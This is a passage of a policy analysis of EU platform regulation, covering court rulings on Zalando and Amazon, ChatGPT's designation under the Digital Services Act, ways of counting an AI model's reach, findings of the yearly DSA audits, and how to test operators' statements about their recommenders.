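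The General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025, for reasons given in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Shoppers count once they are exposed to a partner's information, such as the name, description or photograph of a product, whatever they go on to buy. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen such information. When it sold the same item as a partner, both offers shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, for example. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed.

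The Court was right that sales are a poor measure of exposure. A shopper who scrolls past ten dresses sold by partners and buys Zalando's own shoes adds nothing to the partners' sales but has seen ten of their offers. The figure of 83 million is probably too high, since some visitors must have looked only at Zalando's own goods. But the count would have fallen below the threshold only if more than 38 million people, or 46% of the audience, had used the site in a given month without seeing any partner's product. That seems unlikely on a site that shows both kinds of goods side by side.

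The same presumption could give a worse result elsewhere. Suppose a retailer with 60 million monthly visitors lets other sellers offer only garden furniture, in a section that 2 million people open. If the retailer kept no record of who opened that section, the Commission could count all 60 million. The ruling gives companies with mixed services a good reason to record who sees what, although this means collecting more data about their visitors.

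Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in November 2025. Brandstätter (2025) reported that the company would challenge a "severely flawed definition" of active recipients. According to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), the appeal has six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. If the Court of Justice agrees with Zalando on the burden of proof, the Commission may have to show how many people saw the third-party content, using records that only the operator could have kept.

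Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million recipients but challenged the threshold itself. It argued that a marketplace doesn't create the societal risks for which the EU designed the top tier (Pingen, 2025, *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*). It said that its store sells goods and doesn't spread opinions, unlike a social network funded by advertising. It also claimed that the duties violated its freedom to do business, its freedom of expression, and its rights to property, equal treatment and confidentiality of information.

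The General Court dismissed all these claims on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to do business and may cost a lot, but found the interference justified because a marketplace can sell dangerous products or host illegal content in reviews and advertisements. On equal treatment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025) reports that a threshold based on user numbers is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", because a platform above it may expose a great many people to illegal content.

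The judges applied a lenient test, asking whether law-makers had made an obvious mistake and giving them broad discretion. A threshold of 30 or 60 million would probably also have passed. The judgment makes it hard for a company to escape the top tier by arguing that its kind of business is harmless, but it isn't evidence that a threshold of 45 million separates risky services from safe ones.

Amazon and the Commission both appealed, although the Commission had won. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. The Commission argues that the General Court should never have allowed Amazon to use a challenge to its own designation to attack the law behind it, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission won on that point,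 later companies would find it harder to dispute the threshold at all.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can answer from what its model learned in training, or it can search the web first. OpenAI publishes a DSA count only for the search function. The audience for that function grew more than sixteenfold in about two years:

| Six months ending | Average monthly active recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
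|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | about 120 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is equal to about 41% of the EU's population.

The published average was far above the threshold by October 2025, when a Commission spokesperson told reporters that an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025). The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, but it designated ChatGPT only on 31 August. Shein, the fashion marketplace, was designated just two months after reporting its numbers. The hard question was how to classify ChatGPT search, because the DSA's top tier is open only to online platforms and search engines. Nobody seriously doubted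 that the service had enough users.

The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine had made a similar case in 2023 (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was then about to gain web access. The label also affects liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling it a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

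OpenAI will take on the top tier's duties by January 2027, about 15 months after it first published a figure above the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", which matches the period the DSA prescribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, wrongly gave the end of November 2026, only three months after the designation, as did a news-service summary on the morning of the announcement.

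The status of ordinary chat is unsettled. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe to take together is using the designated search function if ChatGPT looks up the answer online. If it answers from its training alone, the person may get the same mistaken advice from a function that the Commission hasn't designated in its own right. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the functions, but say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate chat itself.

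The Commission has designated only part of a service before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million monthly users. But private messages on WhatsApp are easy to tell apart from channel posts, whereas ChatGPT gives answers with and without a search in the same window, and many users probably don't notice whether it has searched.

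Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around the problem. The DSA requires an operator to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function arguably counts as one. The Commission has also said it can investigate systems related to the designated service. If this argument succeeds, OpenAI will have to consider, for example, how long conversations affect users' mental well-being, even when ChatGPT never searches the web. If it fails, the assessment will still have to cover how the model chooses and presents what it finds online, but it could leave out the people who only chat. OpenAI's DSA figure doesn't show how many of them there are.

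### Adding up the users of an AI model

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT may also run inside hundreds of other companies' apps. The EU's AI Act lists reach among the signs that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, alongside its main test of training compute, but it doesn't explain how to count a model's users across all these products. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but the proposal is the researchers' own and not Commission policy.

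Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harm that appears only when many people use the same model, much as a feed can influence an election only if many people use it. A widely used chatbot might, for example, shift public opinion by tending to frame a political issue in one way, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think that such harms are probably less severe than those from the most capable models, which might help someone build a weapon, but that they are almost certainly happening already.

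They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input to which it responds. Each month, every company that makes the model available would report:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an app or website
- for services without registration, internet addresses that sent more than N requests
- account holders who made more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

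Regulators would choose N. Röttger and colleagues want it to be higher than one, so that people who try a system only once aren't counted, but low enough to include casual users. Internet addresses are the weakest of these measures because one person's phone may use several in a month, and a whole office may share one.

The main difficulty is counting people who use a model through its API. If a travel company builds its app on the model, the developer sees one account making millions of requests and can't tell how many travellers are behind it. So the travel company would report its own users, and the authority would add them to the developer's. Röttger and colleagues rejected simpler methods. Downloads and search trends show that a model is popular but not how many people in the EU use it. In a survey, most people couldn't say which version of which model they had used.

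Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. A company would have to report once it had thousands of users, and they expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would start to count towards systemic risk once its combined users numbered in the millions. They don't give exact figures because nobody has the data to set them. They suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing, for example, a reporting threshold that captures 90% of all use. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the EU to demand such reports.

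#### A worked example

Suppose the EU set the second threshold at 10 million monthly users, and three large products ran on the same model:

| Where people use the model | Reported monthly users |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | 6,000,000 |
| A travel app | 3,000,000 |
| A homework app | 2,000,000 |
| API accounts | 5,000 |
| Total | 11,005,000 |

The model appears to be over the threshold. But suppose 1.5 million people use both the chatbot and the travel app, 1 million use the chatbot and the homework app, and 400,000 use the travel and homework apps. Each of these groups includes the same 300,000 people who use all three. Leaving aside the API accounts, most of which belong to companies, the number of different people is:

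11,000,000 − (1,500,000 + 1,000,000 + 400,000) + 300,000 = 8,400,000

The 300,000 are added back because the total counted them three times and the subtraction then removed them three times. The model's true reach is well under 10 million, and the reported total is 31% too high. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the same person may use a model through several companies, but they expect the effect on the totals to be negligible. That may be true for a model with one dominant product, but it is doubtful when several popular apps share a model, as in this example.

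Without knowing the overlap, the authority could say only that the reach was between 6 million, if every travel and homework user also used the chatbot, and 11 million, if nobody used two products. A survey could narrow the range. It would only have to measure the overlap, and people can report which apps they use even if they don't know which model each app runs on. The companies could instead match their customer lists, which would be more exact but would reveal to each of them, or to the authority, what else their customers use.

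Other errors would make the total too low. If the reporting threshold were 5,000 users, 400 small apps with 1,500 users each would leave 600,000 users unreported. If N were three, someone who sent two requests through each of the three large products would not be counted, despite making six requests in total. A developer might also serve 12 million people through four versions of a model with 3 million users each. Röttger and colleagues propose to count each model separately, so each version would fall well below 10 million unless the authority treated all four as one model.

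### People who never use the system

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article without knowing that AI wrote it, seeing posts that AI selected, or receiving an automated decision. They argue that almost every internet user is indirectly exposed to the major models, so a regulator would learn nothing from a count that included such exposure.

This is a fair objection to counting everyone who has ever read a sentence written by AI, but it is much weaker for decisions about named people. A bank that uses software to refuse loans has a file on everyone it refused, so it can count them. A regulator would still need some limit, because a spam filter also makes automated decisions and affects nearly everyone with an email account. The regulator could count only decisions with serious consequences, such as those about jobs, credit, housing or benefits.

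The DSA has a similar gap. It counts people who see posts that AI selected, but not the owners of websites that a search engine lists. A small hotel that drops from the first page of results to the fifth may lose most of its bookings, yet the DSA counts only the travellers who searched as "active recipients".

In hiring, a program can affect far more people than use it. Suppose 2,000 recruiters at 400 employers use the same program to score 1.6 million job applications a year, and the average applicant sends eight applications to these employers. The program has 2,000 users but affects 200,000 applicants, a hundred times as many. The number of scores is also a poor measure of reach, because it counts the average applicant eight times. But if the program is unfair to an applicant, it is unfair each time it scores them, and the number of scores reflects that repetition while the number of people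 affected does not.

To measure this reach, each employer would have to report how many different people the program had scored, ranked or filtered out, including those no recruiter looked at. The supplier would then have to combine the reports and count anyone who had applied to several employers only once. Matching everyone's names or email addresses would give an exact count, but it would also create a central record of who had applied for which jobs. Matching a small random sample to estimate the overlap would put far fewer people's data at risk, and a regulator doesn't need an exact number unless the total is close to a threshold.

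The length of the counting period also matters. A video app has largely the same audience from month to month, so a monthly average is a good estimate of how many people it affects. Most people look for a job only occasionally. If each of the 200,000 applicants applied in only one month of the year, the program's monthly average would be below 17,000, one-twelfth of the yearly total. A threshold for systems that make one-off decisions should therefore use a yearly count.

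Counts based on applications or claims can miss people an algorithm affects. If an advertising algorithm shows a job advertisement mostly to men, the women who never see it don't apply, so they don't appear in the employer's records. To count them, the advertising company would have to report how many people met the employer's criteria for the advertisement as well as how many saw it. Similarly, when a fraud score leads an agency to stop a family's payments, the agency may have a record of only one claimant, but the children lose the income too, even though the software never scored them. Counting everyone in the household would include them.

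## How the yearly audit of the largest platforms works and what it has found

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit of each very large platform, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure. The auditor checks almost everything the law requires of the platform, from a working contact address to the assessment of systemic risks. If the operator has signed an EU code of conduct, such as the one on illegal hate speech, the auditor also checks whether it has kept those commitments.

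For Google's second audit, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined the company's five top-tier services from June 2024 to May 2025: Search, YouTube, Maps, Shopping and the app store Google Play. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists EY's criticisms and what the company did about each one.

### One audit from contract to publication

The audit starts with a written agreement between the operator and an auditor who meets the law's tests of independence and expertise. The agreement must cover the scope of the audit, the auditor's access and the timetable (Zornetta, *Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026). The auditor attaches it to the final report.

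Before the auditor plans any tests, the operator hands over its risk analyses, details of its internal controls, and its benchmarks. A benchmark is the operator's own reading of a duty, such as the number of hours it allows itself when the law requires it to act "promptly". According to the regulation's explanatory text, published by the Council of the EU, this early disclosure is meant to give the auditor the most appropriate information before it designs the method. The auditor also has the right to access test environments and interview staff.

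In the findings that Google lists, EY applied the same limit to every duty. A service failed a duty if the relevant control worked properly for less than 95% of the year, or if EY found or projected an error rate above 5%. EY could also fail a service for a serious fault that a percentage doesn't capture.

After testing, the auditor gives an opinion on every duty. EY audited 352 duties across the five Google services, about 70 for each. It gave 305 positive opinions, 26 positive opinions with comments and 21 negative ones, so the services met 94% of their duties. But under the delegated regulation, one negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, so all five services failed overall.

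The problems behind the negative opinions varied in seriousness, and at least one was less serious than a problem that received a positive opinion. Google Shopping got a negative opinion because its policy on product ratings lacked a proper summary. YouTube got one because it hadn't published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all 24 official EU languages. Google Play accidentally switched off an option for reporting illegal e-books and audiobooks in its Android app, and some users couldn't use it from January until at least the end of May 2025. They could still report through other apps or a web form, and EY gave a positive opinion with comments.

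For each fault that the operator hasn't already fixed, the auditor recommends a remedy and a deadline. EY gave Google until 28 February 2026 to carry out most of its recommendations. After receiving the recommendations, the operator has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation, but must justify the refusal and show how it will comply by other means.

Google reported that it had resolved 18 of the 21 negative findings, 11 during the audit (including nine left over from the first year) and seven afterwards. The company objected that the all-or-nothing rule is misleading because an isolated mistake or a gap in the paperwork can make the overall opinion negative, even if the operator corrects it before the year ends. This objection is fair, but it applies only to the overall opinion and not to the 21 findings.

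Some of the promised fixes are also less firm than the total suggests. EY found that YouTube had been too slow with three of ten notices from trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority. YouTube said it had improved the process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new version. EY also told YouTube to publish 23 sets of terms in the two languages they lacked, and YouTube agreed to assess those policies and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

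EY signed its reports on 27 August 2025. Operators published that year's reports in late November with confidential passages removed, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). By then some of the conduct EY had examined was almost 18 months old.

### Reasonable assurance and audit risk

The delegated regulation requires "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor who gives it states that the operator complies. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. For example, a reasonable-assurance opinion would be "YouTube handles trusted flaggers' notices without undue delay", while a limited one would be "we found no sign that YouTube delays them". The limited opinion takes much less work to support. According to the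 Council of the EU's text, the Commission chose the stricter standard to get the most rigorous and thorough analysis.

Auditors plan how much testing they need with a formula from financial auditing:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a serious breach exists and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that the breach would arise if the operator had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the operator's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then fail to find it.

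Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% for the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because the advertising system profiles nearly everyone by default, and control risk at 50%, because the filter for minors is new. The highest acceptable detection risk is:

0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%

The auditor therefore needs tests that would catch a serious breach at least seven times out of eight. If the filter were worthless, control risk would be 100% and detection risk could be at most 6.25%. If the filter were very reliable, with a control risk of 20%, detection risk could be as high as 31.25%. Good internal controls make an audit cheaper because the auditor has to test far more when controls are bad.

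The formula is less exact than it looks, because the auditor has to estimate the first two numbers without decades of records showing how often advertising systems break the DSA. If the auditor in the example had put inherent risk at 40%, the permitted detection risk would have doubled to 25%. The formula also treats the three risks as independent, although a company that builds its advertising system carelessly may well build its filter carelessly too.

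One of EY's samples shows how the number of cases affects detection risk. When Google Maps, Play or Shopping rejects a report of illegal content, it must tell the person who made it how to contest the decision. EY found that two of 30 decisions lacked this information, an error rate of 6.7%, which is above the 5% limit. With only one error, the rate would have been 3.3%, within the limit.

Now suppose the information was really missing from 10% of all decisions, twice the limit, and the auditor drew 30 at random. The chance of finding no errors or only one is:

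0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ = 0.042 + 0.141 = 0.183, or about 18%

This is too high for an auditor who can accept only 12.5%. Checking 35 decisions would lower it to about 12%. A small sample can also be unfair to the operator. If only 3% of decisions lacked the information (within the limit), a sample of 30 would still contain two or more errors about 23% of the time. An auditor who also examines the controls has other evidence, but a sample of 30 is only a rough test of whether an operator meets a 5% limit.

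### Five ways of gathering evidence

Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The exceptions were the auditors of Wikipedia and X. Solarova and colleagues list the five ways of gathering evidence that auditors take from this tradition:

- **Inspection** of records, settings or code: EY compared the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender with the main ranking factors that YouTube publishes.
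- **Observation** of staff at work, for example a moderator deciding on a report of illegal content.
- **Inquiry**, usually by interviewing managers.
- **Confirmation** from outsiders: an auditor could ask a trusted flagger when the platform answered its notices.
- **Re-performance** of a procedure by the auditor: Zalando's auditors applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published.

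Inquiry is the easiest of these and the weakest on its own, because a manager may be mistaken or have a reason to make the system sound better than it is. Re-performance gives stronger evidence, but only if the operator has kept enough information for someone else to repeat the work. EY asked all five Google services to document their risk scores more fully so that an auditor could repeat the ratings.

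Auditors can use these techniques to test controls or results. To test the controls on how a platform handles notices, they might check that the software puts urgent cases first and that a supervisor reviews late ones. To test the results, which is called substantive testing, they would sample notices and check how long each one took. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that Booking.com's auditors relied mainly on substantive testing. Zalando had many controls, but its auditors never found them good enough to support an opinion. No service's recommender controls were mature enough for an auditor to rely on alone.

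Auditors' techniques differed widely even for a simple duty. Platforms must let users mark their own posts as commercial, so that an influencer can disclose a paid promotion. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared how the first-round auditors of eight social media platforms checked this. Questioning management was the only step all eight took. Seven checked whether users could reach the disclosure tool, five examined its code, and two checked that the label appeared in the EU's languages. LinkedIn's auditor reported a sample of one video.

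All eight platforms passed, including X, which had no tool for disclosing advertisements and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad. X's auditor recommended a proper label, but X declined, citing the auditor's positive conclusion. YouTube's auditor also gave a positive opinion with comments, and YouTube agreed to add the missing function to its mobile app. Because platforms could meet this duty in very different ways, the opinions alone don't show which ones gave influencers an easy way to disclose an advertisement.

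### Results of the first two rounds

The first round covered 19 services, which had to publish their reports in November 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024). The second round covered 23. Temu and XNXX were also required to publish reports but had not done so by December 2025.

KPMG compared the two rounds. It has an interest in the reputation of these audits, since it audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store, among others, in the first round, but it worked from public reports that anyone can check.

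| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services compared | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive opinions with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions on single duties | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |

The share of negative opinions on single duties almost halved, while the share of services that failed overall hardly moved. Most of this difference arises because a negative opinion on one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose a service has 70 duties, about the average for Google's five services, and each has a 6% chance of a negative opinion, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding any negative opinion is 0.94⁷⁰, or about 1.3%. At 11% per duty, the chance is practically zero. Even at 1% per duty, about half of such services would get a negative overall opinion. Failures are not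 independent, since a badly run company will probably breach several duties at once, but the overall opinion is still a poor measure of progress.

Only Stripchat, which was already leaving the top tier, received a fully positive opinion in 2025. Snapchat's overall opinion was positive with comments. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the many open Commission investigations. X had replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO. It received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although KPMG found no negative opinion on any of X's individual duties.

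The improvement on individual duties is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Four of the 23 services were having their first audit, so the two years don't cover the same services. The percentages also leave out duties on which the auditors reached no conclusion. And an operator can improve its score by producing better paperwork, since many of the first-round criticisms concerned missing documents and controls.

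Audit results worsened for some duties and improved for others. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest the decision. The share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%, the highest for any duty in 2025. The share rose from zero to 23% for the duty to prioritize trusted flaggers' notices, but fell from 26% to 5% for the duty to explain to users why the platform had restricted their content.

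Some of these changes may come from how much there was to test. Auditors can't find many delays in answering trusted flaggers until authorities have approved some flaggers and those flaggers send notices. Google Maps, Play and Shopping each failed this duty because they answered one notice out of four late. KPMG found no negative opinions on giving researchers access to data, but no vetted researcher had requested any during the period. Auditors who examined that duty could judge the operators' written procedures, but not whether researchers would get the data.

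The duties closest to the top tier's purpose had some of the weakest results. Only 32% of services received a fully positive opinion on identifying and assessing their systemic risks, and 30% on reducing them. Another 45% and 43%, respectively, received positive opinions with comments. KPMG found that most services now had a general method for assessing risks, but that their records often lacked detail, especially when they launched new products.

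### Wikipedia's fall

In the first round, Wikipedia's auditor, the specialist firm Holistic AI, found it compliant with all 77 duties that applied, while every other service received a negative opinion. In the second round, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions of any service, about 23%.

Wikipedia's two results are hard to compare, so they don't establish that it got much worse in a year. In 2025 its auditor graded whole articles of the DSA instead of the separate duties within them, and KPMG then applied each grade to every duty in the article. Article 16, on reports of illegal content, has six paragraphs. If the auditor failed Wikipedia on that article because of late replies, KPMG's method could turn one fault into six negative opinions. A service whose auditor graded each duty separately might get one negative opinion and five positive ones for the same fault.

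Wikipedia's perfect score in the first round is also doubtful. Zornetta points out that the auditor found it compliant with a duty to use standard templates for transparency reports, although the law introducing those templates had not yet taken effect. Most likely, the first audit was too generous, the second score exaggerates the number of faults, and Wikipedia did have some real failings. The drop in its score is therefore stronger evidence of differences between audits than of changes to the site.

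### How auditors examined algorithms

In first-round reports, auditors sometimes gave positive opinions on algorithms without publishing any figures to support them. Solarova and colleagues studied four of these reports, about 180 pages in all. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors handled three duties that depend on algorithms: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive data such as health or political opinions to target ads.

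| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared results before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could easily find and change the option | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
| No profiling of minors for advertising | Said it had validated the sorting of users by age | Accepted the age that users stated | Auditors declined to conclude on the wider duty to protect minors |
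| No targeting with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

In its audit of YouTube, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the service distinguishes minors from adults. EY published neither a method nor an accuracy figure. If a platform had 10 million users who were minors, a system that recognised 95% of them would treat 500,000 as adults, and one that recognised 80% would treat 2 million as adults. Either rate might seem "reasonable", so readers need the figure to judge EY's opinion.

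EY accepted a simpler test for Meta's two platforms. The law bans such advertising when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and Meta took this to mean the age the user had given. Meta showed no advertisements at all to users it identified as minors, which protects a 15-year-old who gives her real age but not one who claims to be 19.

KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit. It said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender over the year to confirm that users' choices had worked throughout. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that is typical, platforms get better results when their auditors play down gaps in the evidence than when they report them.

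But four reports are a small basis for such a general claim, and the candid auditor and the negative results both involve the same platform. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, and EY may have put accuracy figures in a confidential annex. That would rebut the charge that EY had no evidence, but the public still couldn't assess that evidence.

An accounting control that works in March will probably work in June unless somebody changes it, but a recommender keeps learning from new data, and its operator often changes the model and the interface. A test on one day is therefore weak evidence of how the recommender works during the rest of the year. EY's standard for Google required a control to work for at least 95% of the period, so it could fail for no more than about 18 days. Auditors can't show that a control met this standard with a single comparison of results before and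 after changing a setting.

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found a broader gap in what the audits covered. EY stated in the introduction to its YouTube report that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did examine parts of YouTube's algorithms where it needed evidence about a particular duty, but a positive opinion on YouTube's compliance with its duties is not a finding that its recommender is safe or works as intended.

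The same gap affects the audit of systemic risks. EY inspected the criteria and reasons behind YouTube's risk scores, but Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had formed its own view of the risks. An auditor could confirm that a platform had followed its scoring method and still miss a serious risk the platform never listed. KPMG's finding that negative opinions on recommenders disappeared in 2025 also calls for caution. Those opinions concern platforms' duties to explain the main ranking factors and offer choices, including one recommender that doesn't profile users. Many services still didn't explain how much weight each factor had.

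### Errors in the platforms' own figures

Audits have been more informative about simpler things, such as whether a platform's published numbers are right. Platforms must publish regular transparency reports on how they moderate content. They must also send a statement of reasons to the Commission's public database each time they remove or restrict content. Zornetta examined what auditors found about these disclosures in all 19 first-round audit reports.

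Twelve services fully met the basic duty to publish a transparency report, and seven did not. Auditors found wrong totals in Booking.com's figures for government orders about illegal or unsafe products. Meta reported that it had miscalculated figures on its moderators. Google combined the suspensions on several services into one total, so readers couldn't tell how many related to YouTube. X refused to discuss its moderators' qualifications and language skills live with the auditors.

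LinkedIn's auditors could not tell whether the figures were right. The company had no full list of the steps and systems it used to produce them, and the process was too complex for the auditors to design another test. The finding is still useful because it shows that LinkedIn couldn't demonstrate how it arrived at its published figures.

Auditors also found problems with the database. Booking.com introduced the necessary functions in stages until April 2024, so some decisions from the preceding months were missing. YouTube sent 14% of its statements later than its own limit of four days. Zalando sent some statements several weeks late, and others that Zalando's records showed as sent were missing from the database.

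But auditors missed at least one discrepancy in public data. X reported 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms, while the database held no statement in which X said it had used automated means. X's auditor still found it fully compliant with the duty to send statements. Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared the transparency reports with the database, although both are public.

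These individual findings are more reliable than Zornetta's totals. She lists 11 of the 19 services as having no outright failures, while KPMG found that only Wikipedia had no negative opinions. Her total for Zalando is zero, but her own table of transparency duties records a failure for it. She and KPMG probably sorted some of the opinions differently, so her totals are a poor basis for ranking the platforms.

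### Undefined terms and missing benchmarks

The auditors have a good defence against some of this criticism. The DSA requires platforms to act "without undue delay", to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content and to describe their recommenders in "plain and intelligible" language. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation sets a number of hours, a number of posts or a test of readability. The regulation requires auditors to be reasonably certain of their conclusions, but leaves them to work out what counts as compliance.

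While the Commission was drafting the regulation, the large audit firms warned that letting each auditor define the criteria would make platforms hard to compare and might undermine the auditor's independence, because the auditor would be writing the standard as well as applying it. Another respondent wanted the Commission to require only limited assurance, because there were few precedents for giving reasonable assurance on anything as complex as a platform's systems. The Commission kept the rules flexible so that good practices could develop.

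In practice the platforms supplied many of the definitions missing from the law. Holznagel found that EY generally copied the law's wording into its criteria for Facebook and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For complaints about moderation, Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours. It treated a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and blocked that user for 24 hours in the country concerned.

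The result of an audit can depend on the benchmark, even when the platform's conduct is the same. For example, a platform might answer 80% of complaints within 24 hours, 92% within 72 hours and 97% within four days. An auditor who allows 5% of answers to be late would fail it on a 24-hour or 72-hour benchmark and pass it on a four-day one. If the platform chooses the benchmark, it therefore largely determines the auditor's opinion.

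Holznagel rejects the auditors' defence. He argues that the law requires them to assess compliance with the DSA and that they must therefore decide what the DSA means, even if different auditors reach different answers. He gives FTI's first-round audit of X as a better example, because FTI applied recognised readability tests to X's terms and published the standard it used.

He is right that an auditor who accepts every definition from the client is no longer checking compliance with the law. At a minimum, an auditor can explain why a definition is acceptable and reject one that plainly isn't. But an audit firm has no authority to settle what a law means. If EY chose 48 hours and Deloitte chose 96, two platforms with identical records could get opposite opinions. For duties that depend on time or quantity, the Commission could publish default figures and require an operator to justify any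 departure from them. This would be harder for systemic risks, because a search engine and a clothes shop face different ones. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards might not keep up with changing algorithms.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the duty to protect minors, under which a platform can no longer rely only on the age that users state. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that the guidelines will influence the third round of audits, for 2025–26. Those audit reports were due in late November 2026, going by the schedule of the first two rounds. The third round also adds the EU's code on disinformation and more detailed rules on researchers' access to data.

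The guidelines are not binding, so an operator could still use stated ages if it explained why that was enough. Auditors could then test the explanation against a published standard, which EY did not have when it accepted Meta's definition in 2024.

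## Testing whether a system works the way its operator says

An auditor who uses an operator's description of its system as the standard can't discover that the description is false. The DSA gives anyone who wants to test such descriptions plenty of statements to check. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and must tell users the main reasons they are seeing an advertisement and who paid for it.

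Regulators can also demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, point out that the law neither lists nor excludes source code as data that vetted researchers can request.

Some of the resulting statements are much easier to test than others. "You are seeing this video because you commented on similar ones" is false if the user has never commented, while "We recommend videos that may interest you" is compatible with almost any feed.

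### From a statement to a test

Suppose a video app tells its users: "If you mark a video 'not interested', we will show you fewer like it." A tester could check this in five steps:

1. **Collect the statement.** The tester records the exact wording, the date and the part of the service it describes. A large platform has many recommenders. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content in some form, so a statement about the homepage may not hold for autoplay.
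2. **Turn it into a prediction that could fail.** "Fewer like it" might become: accounts that mark ten cycling videos "not interested" will see a smaller share of cycling videos over the next week than matched accounts that mark none. The tester decides in advance what counts as a cycling video and how big a difference matters.
3. **Choose the access.** Black-box access is enough here, because the prediction concerns what users see. If the app also said that it never uses a person's contact list for ranking, the tester would need its code, settings and data flows, since a feed could look the same either way.
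4. **Run the test.** Both groups of accounts run at the same time and in the same country, so that a big cycling race affects them equally.
5. **Report the result.** Each statement held, failed or could not be tested. For a statement in the last group, the tester names the missing evidence, which a regulator can then demand.

If a tester reports only the failures, readers can't tell whether the operator's other statements passed or couldn't be tested. Vague wording would then help the operator, because a statement too vague to test would look the same as one that had passed.

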